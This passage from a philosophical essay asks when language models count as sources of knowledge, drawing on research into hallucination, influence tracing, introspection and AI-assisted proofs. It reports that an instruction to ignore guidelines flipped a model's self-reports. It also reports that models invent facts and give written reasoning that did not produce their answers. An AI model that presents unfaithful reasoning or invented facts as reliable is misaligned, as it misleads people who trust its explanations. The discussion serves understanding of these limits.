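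Most of the tightly limited emergencies still ended in failure, but the codes worked something like small languages. Models could interpret some combinations of signs that they had never used. Newcomers who had seen the messages and the resulting actions, but not the discussions in which a pair agreed on its code, could take over one side of the exchange with varying success. One newcomer succeeded in 97 percent of rounds, compared with 85 percent for the original pair, while another succeeded in 55 percent, compared with 94 percent for the original pair. Newcomers also queried unfamiliar signs with messages such as "P7?". Because the Veyru is fictional, no human text had used "P7" for a treatment of it.

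On a standard theory that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a person who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular individual. If models have intentions, "Marion Starlight" needs no special explanation. If they don't, we must either find a new theory of how names come to refer or deny that this one refers to anybody.

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to make it more plausible that a model has intentions. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate, easily derived predictions in a wide range of circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground explains nothing, since nobody can tell independently when an apple wants this. But if a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will stop after a few cups and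 want more tomorrow.

Models seem closer to the friend. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, the model may answer that Lu reads French and holds office hours. In principle, the model's training and its billions of numbers explain this answer completely, but nobody could use them to predict it by hand. It is easy to predict by supposing that the model believes what the user said about Lu. By contrast, a description of ELIZA's lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it does. Interpretationists don't require consciousness or much intelligence for belief, and many philosophers already attribute beliefs to fish.

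For an interpretationist, a coined name is one more thing that intentions would explain. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such names provide some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The strength of this evidence depends on how well someone can explain the names without appealing to those mental states.

They consider four ways human intentions might supply the missing reference. Human ratings in fine-tuning can't be essential, they argue, because models without such training also seem to produce meaningful text. The user's intentions can't be essential either, since a random process might happen to feed the model the same request, and the name would seem to refer just as well. Readers' interpretations are more promising, but relying on them would make too many things meaningful. If frogs evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could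 learn about the weather from the croak, but the croak would not be a word.

The remaining possible source of meaning is the designers' intentions. A precise thermometer can show a temperature that no one has ever thought about, and the number refers to that temperature because the makers intended the display to work that way. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* extends this explanation to chatbots, which their designers built to give true and relevant answers. Lederman and Mahowald reply that one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the same invented name had a meaning in one team's output and none in the other's.

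I think the conduit theorist has a better reply, which is that the name gets its reference from the words around it. This requires no further intentions. People have long introduced names by description, as the Victorian press did with Jack the Ripper. "Marion Starlight" comes with a description in ordinary words, whose meaning bibliotechnists can already explain. The model could also have inherited the practice of naming, which seems to pass Lederman and Mahowald's own test, because a model trained on text in which names kept changing their bearers would presumably produce names that did the same. The reply also fits the view in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, where Pepp, like Stone and Stojnić, traces the meaning of a model's words to the language and not to their producer. The Veyru codes could be explained similarly, because the researchers had described the symptoms and treatments in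 English before the models abbreviated anything.

Much of the description of Marion Starlight fits not only Robespierre but also Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre alone, something besides the printed words must determine that, most obviously a choice the model made before it started writing. But the model may not have made such a choice. Researchers could test this by returning to the same point in the conversation many times and asking who Marion Starlight is. If the answers varied, the name probably never referred to a definite person. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that coined names mean nothing, though bibliotechnists who accepted it would have to dismiss text that certainly looks meaningful.

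As with the dispute over assertion, none of this changes Karl's evidence about his rice, because even a model with real intentions might have learned everything it knows about leftovers from one unreliable cookbook.

### Inherited and live correction

Brett Reynolds, in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes a kind of inheritance that does bear on evidence. Food agencies changed their advice about leftover rice after people fell ill and laboratories identified the bacteria. A model trained on the resulting text may inherit the effects of this correction, though it has never had contact with a patient or a laboratory. Reynolds calls this "derivative answerability".

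To count as derivative, a model's words must do more than descend from human text. Propagandists revise their writing to suit their audience or their party, and a model trained on propaganda inherits the effects of those revisions. The model would also pass Lederman and Mahowald's test, since propaganda is intelligible.

Now suppose inspectors discover tomorrow that a popular storage box lets bacteria in. A model whose training has ended can't reflect this, however good its sources were. To do so, it would need live correction, a working path by which a new error can be detected and can change what the source says. Reynolds lists five requirements for such a path:

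1. Information about the subject must reach the system.
2. The system must be able to register that something is wrong.
3. The check must not simply repeat the original mistake.
4. The result must be specific enough to guide a change.
5. The system must be able to make that change in time, and the change must be an improvement.

If a separate device correctly signals that a thermometer has drifted but everyone ignores the alarm, only the last requirement is unmet, yet the thermometer stays wrong.

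The requirements apply to a model together with the tools, records and people connected to it, so the same model can have live correction on one occasion but not on another. When Karl's chatbot searches the inspectors' website, the news about storage boxes can change its answer. If Karl corrects the chatbot himself, it may give the right answer for the rest of the conversation, but the next user will get the old answer unless the system stores his correction.

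Training on automatically checked results is an intermediate case. Errors change the model during training, but afterwards the model keeps what it learned and new errors no longer change it. Reynolds points out that a model that has learned arithmetic from a checker still can't confirm whether today's figure is right. But because the corrections in training came from a test, the model's later answers may owe their accuracy to something other than human testimony.

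Reynolds also argues that models inherit the products of testimonial practice but not its standing. Centuries of reporting, challenging and retracting have shaped the sentences a model produces. In its exchange with Karl, however, the model takes no responsibility for what it says, and it is not a normal hearer of other people's testimony either. Like the assurance view, this argument ties testimony to responsibility. Live correction can't settle whether a model has testimonial standing, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for testimony. A dead scientist's book is still her testimony, though no new discovery can alter it, and a monitor that recalibrates itself every morning has live correction but does not testify.

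If the account is right, models working from text alone should make errors especially often on exact quotations, identifiers and author lists, and access to records should reduce these errors in particular. Image input should help a system recognize objects without making it much better at precise measurement. Reynolds also proposes a medical experiment in which some answers are in published guidelines and others require a new measurement from the patient. Access to records should mainly improve the guideline answers, and a measuring tool should mainly improve the answers about the patient. If records alone improved both equally, this would count against the account. A further experiment would give a model one of two checkers that are equally accurate and have the same information. The checker whose mistakes overlap less with the model's should be more useful.

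The expected result in the medical experiment would be fairly weak support for the account, as Reynolds recognizes, because a simpler theory, that systems do better when they have the relevant information, also predicts it. To justify its extra complexity, the account has to predict the effects of new combinations of tools and tasks better than the simpler theory does, without anyone adjusting its categories after seeing the results. So far Reynolds has offered designs and simulations for these comparisons, but no results from real systems. The distinction between inherited and live correction can be drawn without those results. A model could have learned from the best food scientists and still, without a search or some other source of news, tell Karl that the faulty storage box is fine.

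## How much of what a model says comes from what people wrote?

A chatbot that lacks the news about the storage box is out of date as a conduit would be, because it repeats what its sources said at the time. If a model is only a conduit, it should also say nothing that isn't already in some source, be no more accurate than its best source, and be unable to tell Karl a fact that no source states. Researchers have tested versions of all three predictions.

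### Looking for the source

Searching the training text for the words of an answer can turn up matching passages, but a matching passage need not be the source. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that does this search in real time for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It shows users which long, distinctive passages of an answer appear word for word in that data. *InfiniSearch* (2026) gives the example of an answer with a list of symptoms that also appeared in the training text, but in documents about very different causes. Similarly, Karl's chatbot might tell him that rice "keeps for three days in the refrigerator", and a search might find those words on a page about ham.

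Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for training documents that influenced a model's answers, rather than documents with matching words. They estimated how much the probability of an answer would change if a particular document had counted for more or less in training. Retraining the model without each document would be more direct, but would take far too much computation. They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems.

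For the factual questions, the correct answer often appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents. This happened for 55 percent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. Some of these documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, so a search for the answer's English words would have missed them. (The models had answered half of the factual questions wrongly, so the percentages don't measure how often a correct answer has a traceable source.)

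For the mathematical problems, by contrast, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for only two problems with the smaller model and for none with the larger, but documents showing the method did appear. For problems about the slope of a line through two points, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers.

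The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so the answers might have come from documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, they found steps of the solution in sampled documents that had little influence, so the models' answers evidently did not depend on retrieving the steps from text.

The study used small models doing easy sums and ignored the influence of fine-tuning, but it suggests that the conduit view is roughly right about many factual answers and wrong about calculated ones. If Karl learns from a textbook how to calculate a slope and then works out how steep his cellar stairs are, his answer isn't something he read in the textbook.

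### Invented facts

Some of a model's false answers have no source, because nobody ever wrote them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

This explanation depends on how much the training text leaves out. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthday notices, all correct, and 200 of them are the only notice about that person. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share, 20 percent, to estimate the chance that the next notice would be about someone not yet mentioned. Pretraining teaches a model to match the overall pattern of such notices, including notices about people missing from its training text, so it will produce birthdays for them too. Nearly all of these birthdays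 will be false, because nothing in the training text distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least about

*s* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of training examples that are the only one on their subject, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated, in the sense they need, if the answers it treats as fairly probable make up the same share of its own output as of the kind of text it learned from. The full formula subtracts two further terms, which become negligible when there are many training examples and many possible wrong answers.

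A faithful conduit avoids these errors by being badly calibrated. A model that only repeated the 1,000 correct notices would never be wrong. But those notices would make up all of its output and only about 80 percent of the notices people write, so *δ* would be 0.2 and the minimum error rate would be 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Ordinary pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, which improves the model's predictions of text but makes it worse at relaying what people wrote.

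The proof uses the number of people mentioned only once in the text to estimate how many are never mentioned, and the errors it guarantees are mainly about this second group. It doesn't show that models tend to invent the facts they have read only once.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the result, which didn't cover models that can say "I don't know". Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations and found that the rate of invention rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts mentioned only once. Repeating some of the training examples lowered the rate but made the models less well calibrated. In some cases, repeating about 6 percent of the examples halved the rate.

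Fine-tuning could train a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for that answer, so a model that always guesses will score higher than one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. They suggest telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90 percent, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. A model that is 80 percent sure would then expect to score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, and would do better with "I don't know", which scores zero.

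Training text contains many mistakes, and a model that gives a false answer by repeating one is behaving like a conduit. The invented birthdays do count against the conduit view, because no one had written them, but they give Karl no reason to trust the model more.

### Being more accurate than every source

A model can also depart from its sources and improve on them. Suppose three food columnists answer yes-or-no questions about whether leftovers are safe. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that a majority of them is right is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are:

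0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

If a model learned from all three columnists and always gave the majority's answer, it would be right 78.4 percent of the time, more often than any one of them, even though it had learned everything from them.

The gain disappears if the columnists all copied the same leaflet, because they would make the same mistakes and the majority would be right 70 percent of the time. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each columnist were right 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 35 percent of the time.

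The way a system picks words can have the same effect as counting votes, although the model doesn't count them explicitly. If two of the three columnists say that a dish is unsafe, a model trained on their columns will give "unsafe" a probability of about two-thirds. A system that picks words according to their probabilities will still produce "safe" a third of the time. Developers can adjust how often this happens with a setting called temperature. At a temperature near zero, the system almost always picks the most probable word, which here is the majority's answer.

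In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with chess. They trained small models on written records of human games from the website Lichess, including only players rated below a certain limit. The models learned to predict the next character of the record without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against a chess program.

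At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500, better than every player they had learned from. At the ordinary temperature, neither model outplayed the best of those players, which agrees with a proof in the same paper that a model can't beat its best source by reproducing the exact mixture of its sources' answers, if every source contributes equally to every question.

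Most of the improvement came from a few positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move, but different players make different terrible moves. The good move in a given position is often the most popular, so a system that always picks the most popular move avoids most blunders.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players at this level vary less in their choices, and found some evidence of this in the games. A player rated 1000 may be like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes, because there are things he has never learned. Voting can't produce a good move that hardly anyone plays. So Zhang and colleagues deny that their result shows models finding solutions that a human expert could not.

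Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this kind of improvement "denoising" and describe two others. They invented a world of fictional people, places and facts, generated texts from imaginary experts who each knew part of it, and trained models on those texts. In the denoising experiment, 100 experts each had 20 percent of the facts right, yet the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts' errors were spread across many possible wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common one.

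Denoising fails when most people share a mistake. A model can still do well by "selection" if people who know a subject write about it more than people who don't. In the selection experiment, each expert knew as little as 1 percent of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model was almost always right. This may be how a chatbot learns many facts about food safety, since microbiologists write more about the bacteria in rice than astronomers do. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also describes experiments in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, based on how well each source's statements fitted the rest of the training data.

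"Generalization" means combining facts when no single expert knows them all. Suppose one expert knows who designed a bridge and another knows where the designer was born. A model that has learned from both might be able to give the birthplace of the bridge's designer. Abreu and colleagues found that this was much harder for their model. It answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common country. Its accuracy rose above 60 percent when it could write down the linking fact, in this example the designer's name, before answering.

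The prediction that a model is never more accurate than its best source is therefore false. A defender of the conduit view can instead claim that a model is never more accurate than the best way of combining its sources. But Karl has not read thousands of pages about rice and counted the opinions. If a model has in effect done this for him, its answer can be better evidence than any page he has read, even though people wrote all the text the answer is based on.

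### Facts that no source states

In the bridge example, each half of the answer was written down somewhere. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact that was only implicit in many separate documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between a place called "City 50337" and well-known cities. One statement put it 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. No statement named the place or its country, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away.

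The researchers then asked what City 50337 was. City 50337 was Paris, and other code numbers stood for Tokyo, Lagos, New York and São Paulo. The models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had learned. When choosing between the food of the hidden city's country and that of neighbouring countries, they gave the right food a probability of 57 percent.

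The fine-tuned models had probably worked out the city during training, rather than memorizing the distances and working it out when someone asked. When the researchers gave an ordinary GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the statements together with the question, it essentially failed.

In another experiment, each training example reported a single flip of a coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Yet models trained on the 80 percent coin consistently gave "80 percent" a higher probability than models trained on the 70 percent coin did. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all 8 with GPT-4.

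Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. The models often failed on more complicated patterns, and the researchers had built the training data around the hidden facts. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, and both models are now old.

These results refute the prediction that a model can't output information that isn't stated in any source. The distances jointly imply the city, so the information was in the sources all along, as a defender of the conduit view might point out. The same is true when a detective works out the culprit from the statements of twenty witnesses, none of whom named him, yet nobody would say that the detective was passing on their accusation.

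Other unstated facts don't follow from the sources, and a model can only guess at them. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties and DNA changes with specified effects. They counted how many proposals exactly matched results from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models produced more of these matches when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

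This is the same share that Kalai and colleagues connect with invented birthdays, because discoveries and inventions both lie outside what a model has read. Chemistry, unlike birthdays, has patterns that make some guesses better than others. If a model's plausible guesses have a probability *g* of being true, it will make *g*/(1 − *g*) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood if *g* is a half, and one for every nine falsehoods if *g* is a tenth. A chemist can test the formulas in a laboratory, but someone who can't has no way to tell the discoveries from the falsehoods.

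### Learning from checked answers

Developers can also build the test into training by using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the usual rule, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing for the reasoning itself. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1, which received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its response in the right format. During this training, the model began to check its own work and reconsider its steps, though neither habit was directly rewarded.

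Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming problem and 4 of the programs pass the test. The model wrote all 100 with habits it had mostly acquired from people, but the information about which 4 work came from running the programs, not from any person. Each test supplies at most the answer to one yes-or-no question, but a developer can run millions of them.

When a model is trained by checking its answers, how much it relies on testimony depends on where the correct answers come from. If a teacher wrote the answer key for a set of math problems, the model's final answers still depend on the teacher's word, even if it finds its own way to them. If a computer runs the model's program to see whether it sorts a list correctly, someone chose the test, but nobody vouched for the solution. This second kind of training can therefore remove a mistake that all the sources share, which voting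 among the sources cannot do.

Reinforcement learning still depends heavily on what the model learned from people. If none of the model's 100 attempts at a problem succeeds, there is nothing to reward. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this problem is especially severe when the model has not encountered the subject or the style of reasoning before. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the training "identifies and reinforces effective reasoning patterns" in a pretrained model. On this description, human text provides many of the candidate methods, and the tests determine which ones the model relies on.

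A correct answer also doesn't show that the model reached it through the reasoning printed above it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by cutting the written reasoning short at various points and checking whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same with most of the reasoning gone, the reasoning did little to produce it. The study concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make them depend on the written reasoning. This matters little to a user who can check each step, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But someone who trusts an answer because the explanation sounds careful may be relying on text that had no part in producing the answer.

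### What models say about themselves

If Karl asks his chatbot whether it is conscious, there is no known correct answer to check its reply against, but for one small model researchers know in unusual detail where the reply came from. Šekrst traced the stock denial to the example dialogues used in fine-tuning and counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appears in different training texts. It does not appear in the 383 billion words and word fragments of the Pile, a collection of text used for pretraining. It appears about once per 3.6 billion in the pretraining text that stood in for OLMo 2's, and 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues.

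The model's behaviour changed at the same point. After pretraining, OLMo 2 gave "feelings" a probability of about 0.1 percent as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". After training on the example dialogues, that probability was about 25 percent. The next stage, training on preferred and rejected answers, reduced the share of answers that claimed consciousness from 25 to 12 percent.

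The finished model's answers depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked directly whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times out of 25. When they told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times out of 25. When they asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times out of 25, with details such as walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. The conduit view would predict all of these results.

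Šekrst argues that a statement about an inner state is evidence of that state only if the state helped to produce it. If Ines tells Karl that her feet hurt, he learns something because she probably wouldn't have said it if they didn't. He would learn nothing about her feet today from a recording of her saying it last year. Nothing in the model's training connected its denials of consciousness, or its claims to be conscious, with any state it was in, because the people who wrote and compared the answers could not see its states. Neither is therefore good evidence. *The Inconsistency Critique* calls this problem the "credibility trap". Any training that shapes what a system says about its inner states gives people a reason to doubt what it says, whether developers teach it to deny consciousness, claim it or express uncertainty.

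The models in Šekrst's study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. Some evidence also suggests that models can describe themselves without copying a description. *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites work by Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour.

Asking a model about its internal activity at a particular moment is a better test, since no training text could describe that activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed this activity directly. For example, he recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity while it read a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In one such trial,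 Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected thought that seemed to concern loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, both released in 2025, succeeded about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may make up further details, such as how intense the thought felt.

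In another experiment, he inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated question. When he asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity just before that reply, the model accepted the word as its own choice. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so it could not have caused the difference in the model's answers.

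Injecting a concept might merely make related words more likely, without the model detecting anything about its own state. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reduces this worry by injecting a concept during one part of a conversation and removing it before asking about it. The models' responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. The paper interprets this as the model using a remaining trace of the concept, which falls short of a general capacity to monitor its own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also kept the visible text fixed while changing the internal activity, and found that the models' reports changed with it.

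Training a model to report its states accurately doesn't guarantee that the reports depend on those states. Karl might say he is hungry every day at noon because he has seen the clock. He would usually be right, but he would say the same on a day when he wasn't hungry. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary fine-tuning on examples leads a model's reports to rely on signals that accompany the state rather than on the state itself. When they artificially changed the state during training and taught the model to report the changed value, its reports became more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data.

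These experiments show that a model can sometimes report a fact about itself that no person has written down. They work because the researcher knows which concept she injected and can compare it with the model's report. To check "I have no feelings" in this way, she would first need a way to identify feelings in a model without relying on what the model says.

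## Do discoveries made by models make them original sources?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, objected that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers containing the answers. Weil deleted the post. The search was useful because Bloom had not known about the papers, but the model had only passed on other people's discoveries.

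By May 2026 that description no longer fitted every case, because an AI system had disproved a conjecture of Erdős's that had stood for 80 years. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a *Nature* article by Philip Ball. He thinks the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though it also combined ideas that mathematicians had already published. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) was less impressed by AI mathematics in general, and wrote that the systems were "still mostly rehashing techniques they absorbed from the existing literature".

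But even a rehashed technique can produce a result that no source contains. The small models that calculated slopes from formulas in their training text did this on a tiny scale. Mathematicians also often prove new theorems by old methods, and they get credit for them.

### The proofs of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. It says that, apart from one well-understood family, all the zeros lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish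 line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The proof therefore involved human guidance, and outsiders can't tell exactly how much of it is Claude's work. But if Alpöge's account is right, the model supplied late steps that came from neither him nor its training text, since nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone who read one line per second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish. Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the day after the release, following several independent checks.

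A shorter version, of 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also confirmed the proof of a more general hypothesis about a family of similar functions. Reading the shorter version at one line per second would take about 21 hours, and understanding it would take far longer.

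The kernel establishes that the last line follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the last line states the Riemann hypothesis and that the axioms include no extra assumption. A mathematician can do this by reading the definitions used in the final statement, which are a small part of the whole.

Two of OpenAI's results from the same autumn are even harder to describe as repetition. One concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. OpenAI's system proved that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). A model that only repeated the most common view in its sources would have given 2 as the answer.

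The other result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is as hard as the hardest problems in a large and important class. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Castelvecchi's description of the systems, published in May, doesn't fit this proof.

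### Whose word do mathematicians take?

If Alpöge had posted only Claude's statement that the Riemann hypothesis is true, mathematicians would have learned very little, since most of them already thought so. They now accept it as proved because a checker has verified every step of the proof, and they would have accepted the same proof from an anonymous stranger.

In a similar case, which Uzunoglu and colleagues mention in passing, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and published it in July 2026. The conjecture is that if a set of polynomial formulas meets a certain simple condition, other polynomial formulas can always undo it. The counterexample resembles the imaginary 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, because anyone with algebra software can check that its formulas meet the condition and that no polynomial formulas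 undo them.

So whether a model's result is new is a separate question from whether anyone believes it on the model's word. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a dream of a snake biting its tail. The idea was new, but no chemist believes in the ring because of the dream. Karl, by contrast, relies on the chatbot for its answer about rice, even though the answer contains nothing that food agencies haven't published.

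### Computer proof before language models

Philosophers began to argue about trust in machine mathematics after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. For part of the proof, a computer checked well over a thousand configurations, which took more than a thousand hours of computing time.

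Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what a proof is. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning they can go through all of it and see that it is right. Nobody could do this for the configurations the computer checked, so mathematicians had to rely on the report that a certain machine, running a certain program, had given certain results. Tymoczko compared this to the report of an experiment.

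Tymoczko also imagined a Martian genius called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs that other Martians can follow. Later he announces results whose justification is too long for anyone to follow, and Martian mathematicians start to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, though people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

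A language model that gives a bare answer is much like Simon. It may have an impressive record, but nobody can follow how it arrived at the answer. For the Riemann hypothesis, however, Simon had to write everything down in a form that a much simpler machine could check. Mathematicians know the rules that machine follows, so relying on it is closer to relying on an ordinary instrument.

In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge argued that people are entitled to accept anything they understand that someone or something presents to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and that reason aims at truth. *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) applies this to machines. If a computer carries out reasoning for people, its printout can give them a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge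 whose justification doesn't depend on experience. They use their eyes only to receive the message, as they do when they read a proof in a book. Burge therefore denied that relying on a machine turns mathematics into an experimental science.

Under this entitlement, Karl could accept the chatbot's answer about his rice without knowing anything about its record, because he understands the answer and the chatbot presents it as true. But pretraining teaches a model to write intelligible sentences whether or not they are true, as DeepSeek's three invented birthdays for Adam Kalai show. Intelligibility is therefore a much weaker sign of reason than it was when nearly all intelligible sentences came from people. A user who has learned this has the kind of reason for doubt that can cancel the entitlement under Burge's principle.

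In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Duede and Kevin Davey agree with Burge that Appel and Haken gained a priori knowledge from their program, because it only automated reasoning that mathematicians already understood. Nobody can tell whether what happens inside a language model corresponds to any human form of reasoning, so Duede and Davey conclude that people can't get a priori knowledge from its output in the same way. They can get it, however, if someone attaches a proof checker that automates the human way of checking proofs, even if the model remains completely opaque and the proof is too long for any person to read.

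The Riemann proof fits this description closely. Claude's reliability is also irrelevant to whether the theorem is true. The proof would be no less certain if Claude had produced a thousand wrong ones first. Anyone who doubts the theorem now has to doubt the kernel, the computers that ran it or the statement at the end, and independent checks make the first two hard to doubt.

### A case where the model's answer counted

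Most research does not come with a machine-checked proof in Lean. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A world expert would typically need about a day or less for each one. The calculations were unpublished, so the model could not have remembered the answers. It got 49 of the 50 final answers right. Several of these were first marked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, which turned out to contain the errors.

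Before anyone discovered this, an expert and a model had only disagreed, and whether the expert's work was worth rechecking depended on how reliable each was. Suppose that experts' solutions are right 95 percent of the time and the model's 90 percent, that their mistakes are independent, and that two wrong answers never agree. The expert is right and the model wrong in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 percent of cases. The reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 percent, and both are wrong in 0.5 percent. When the two disagree, the expert is therefore right in 9.5 out of 14.5 cases, or about 66 percent, compared with 95 percent before anyone saw the model's answer. If the model is right 98 percent of the time, as Astra was on these problems, the expert's chance of being right falls to about 28 percent.

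So an answer from a good enough model, even without an explanation, can be a strong reason to suspect that a published solution is wrong, though a new calculation is needed to settle the matter. If people recheck only the disagreements, the test probably overstates the accuracy of both the expert and the model slightly, because a mistake they share still counts as correct.

A physicist who needs a fifty-first calculation of the same kind, and can't spare a day to check it, could reasonably use the model's result. Nobody has published the answer, so she can't be relying on a person who worked it out, and she isn't relying on a checker either. Her evidence is the model's output and its track record, so in this case the model is the original source of what she learns.

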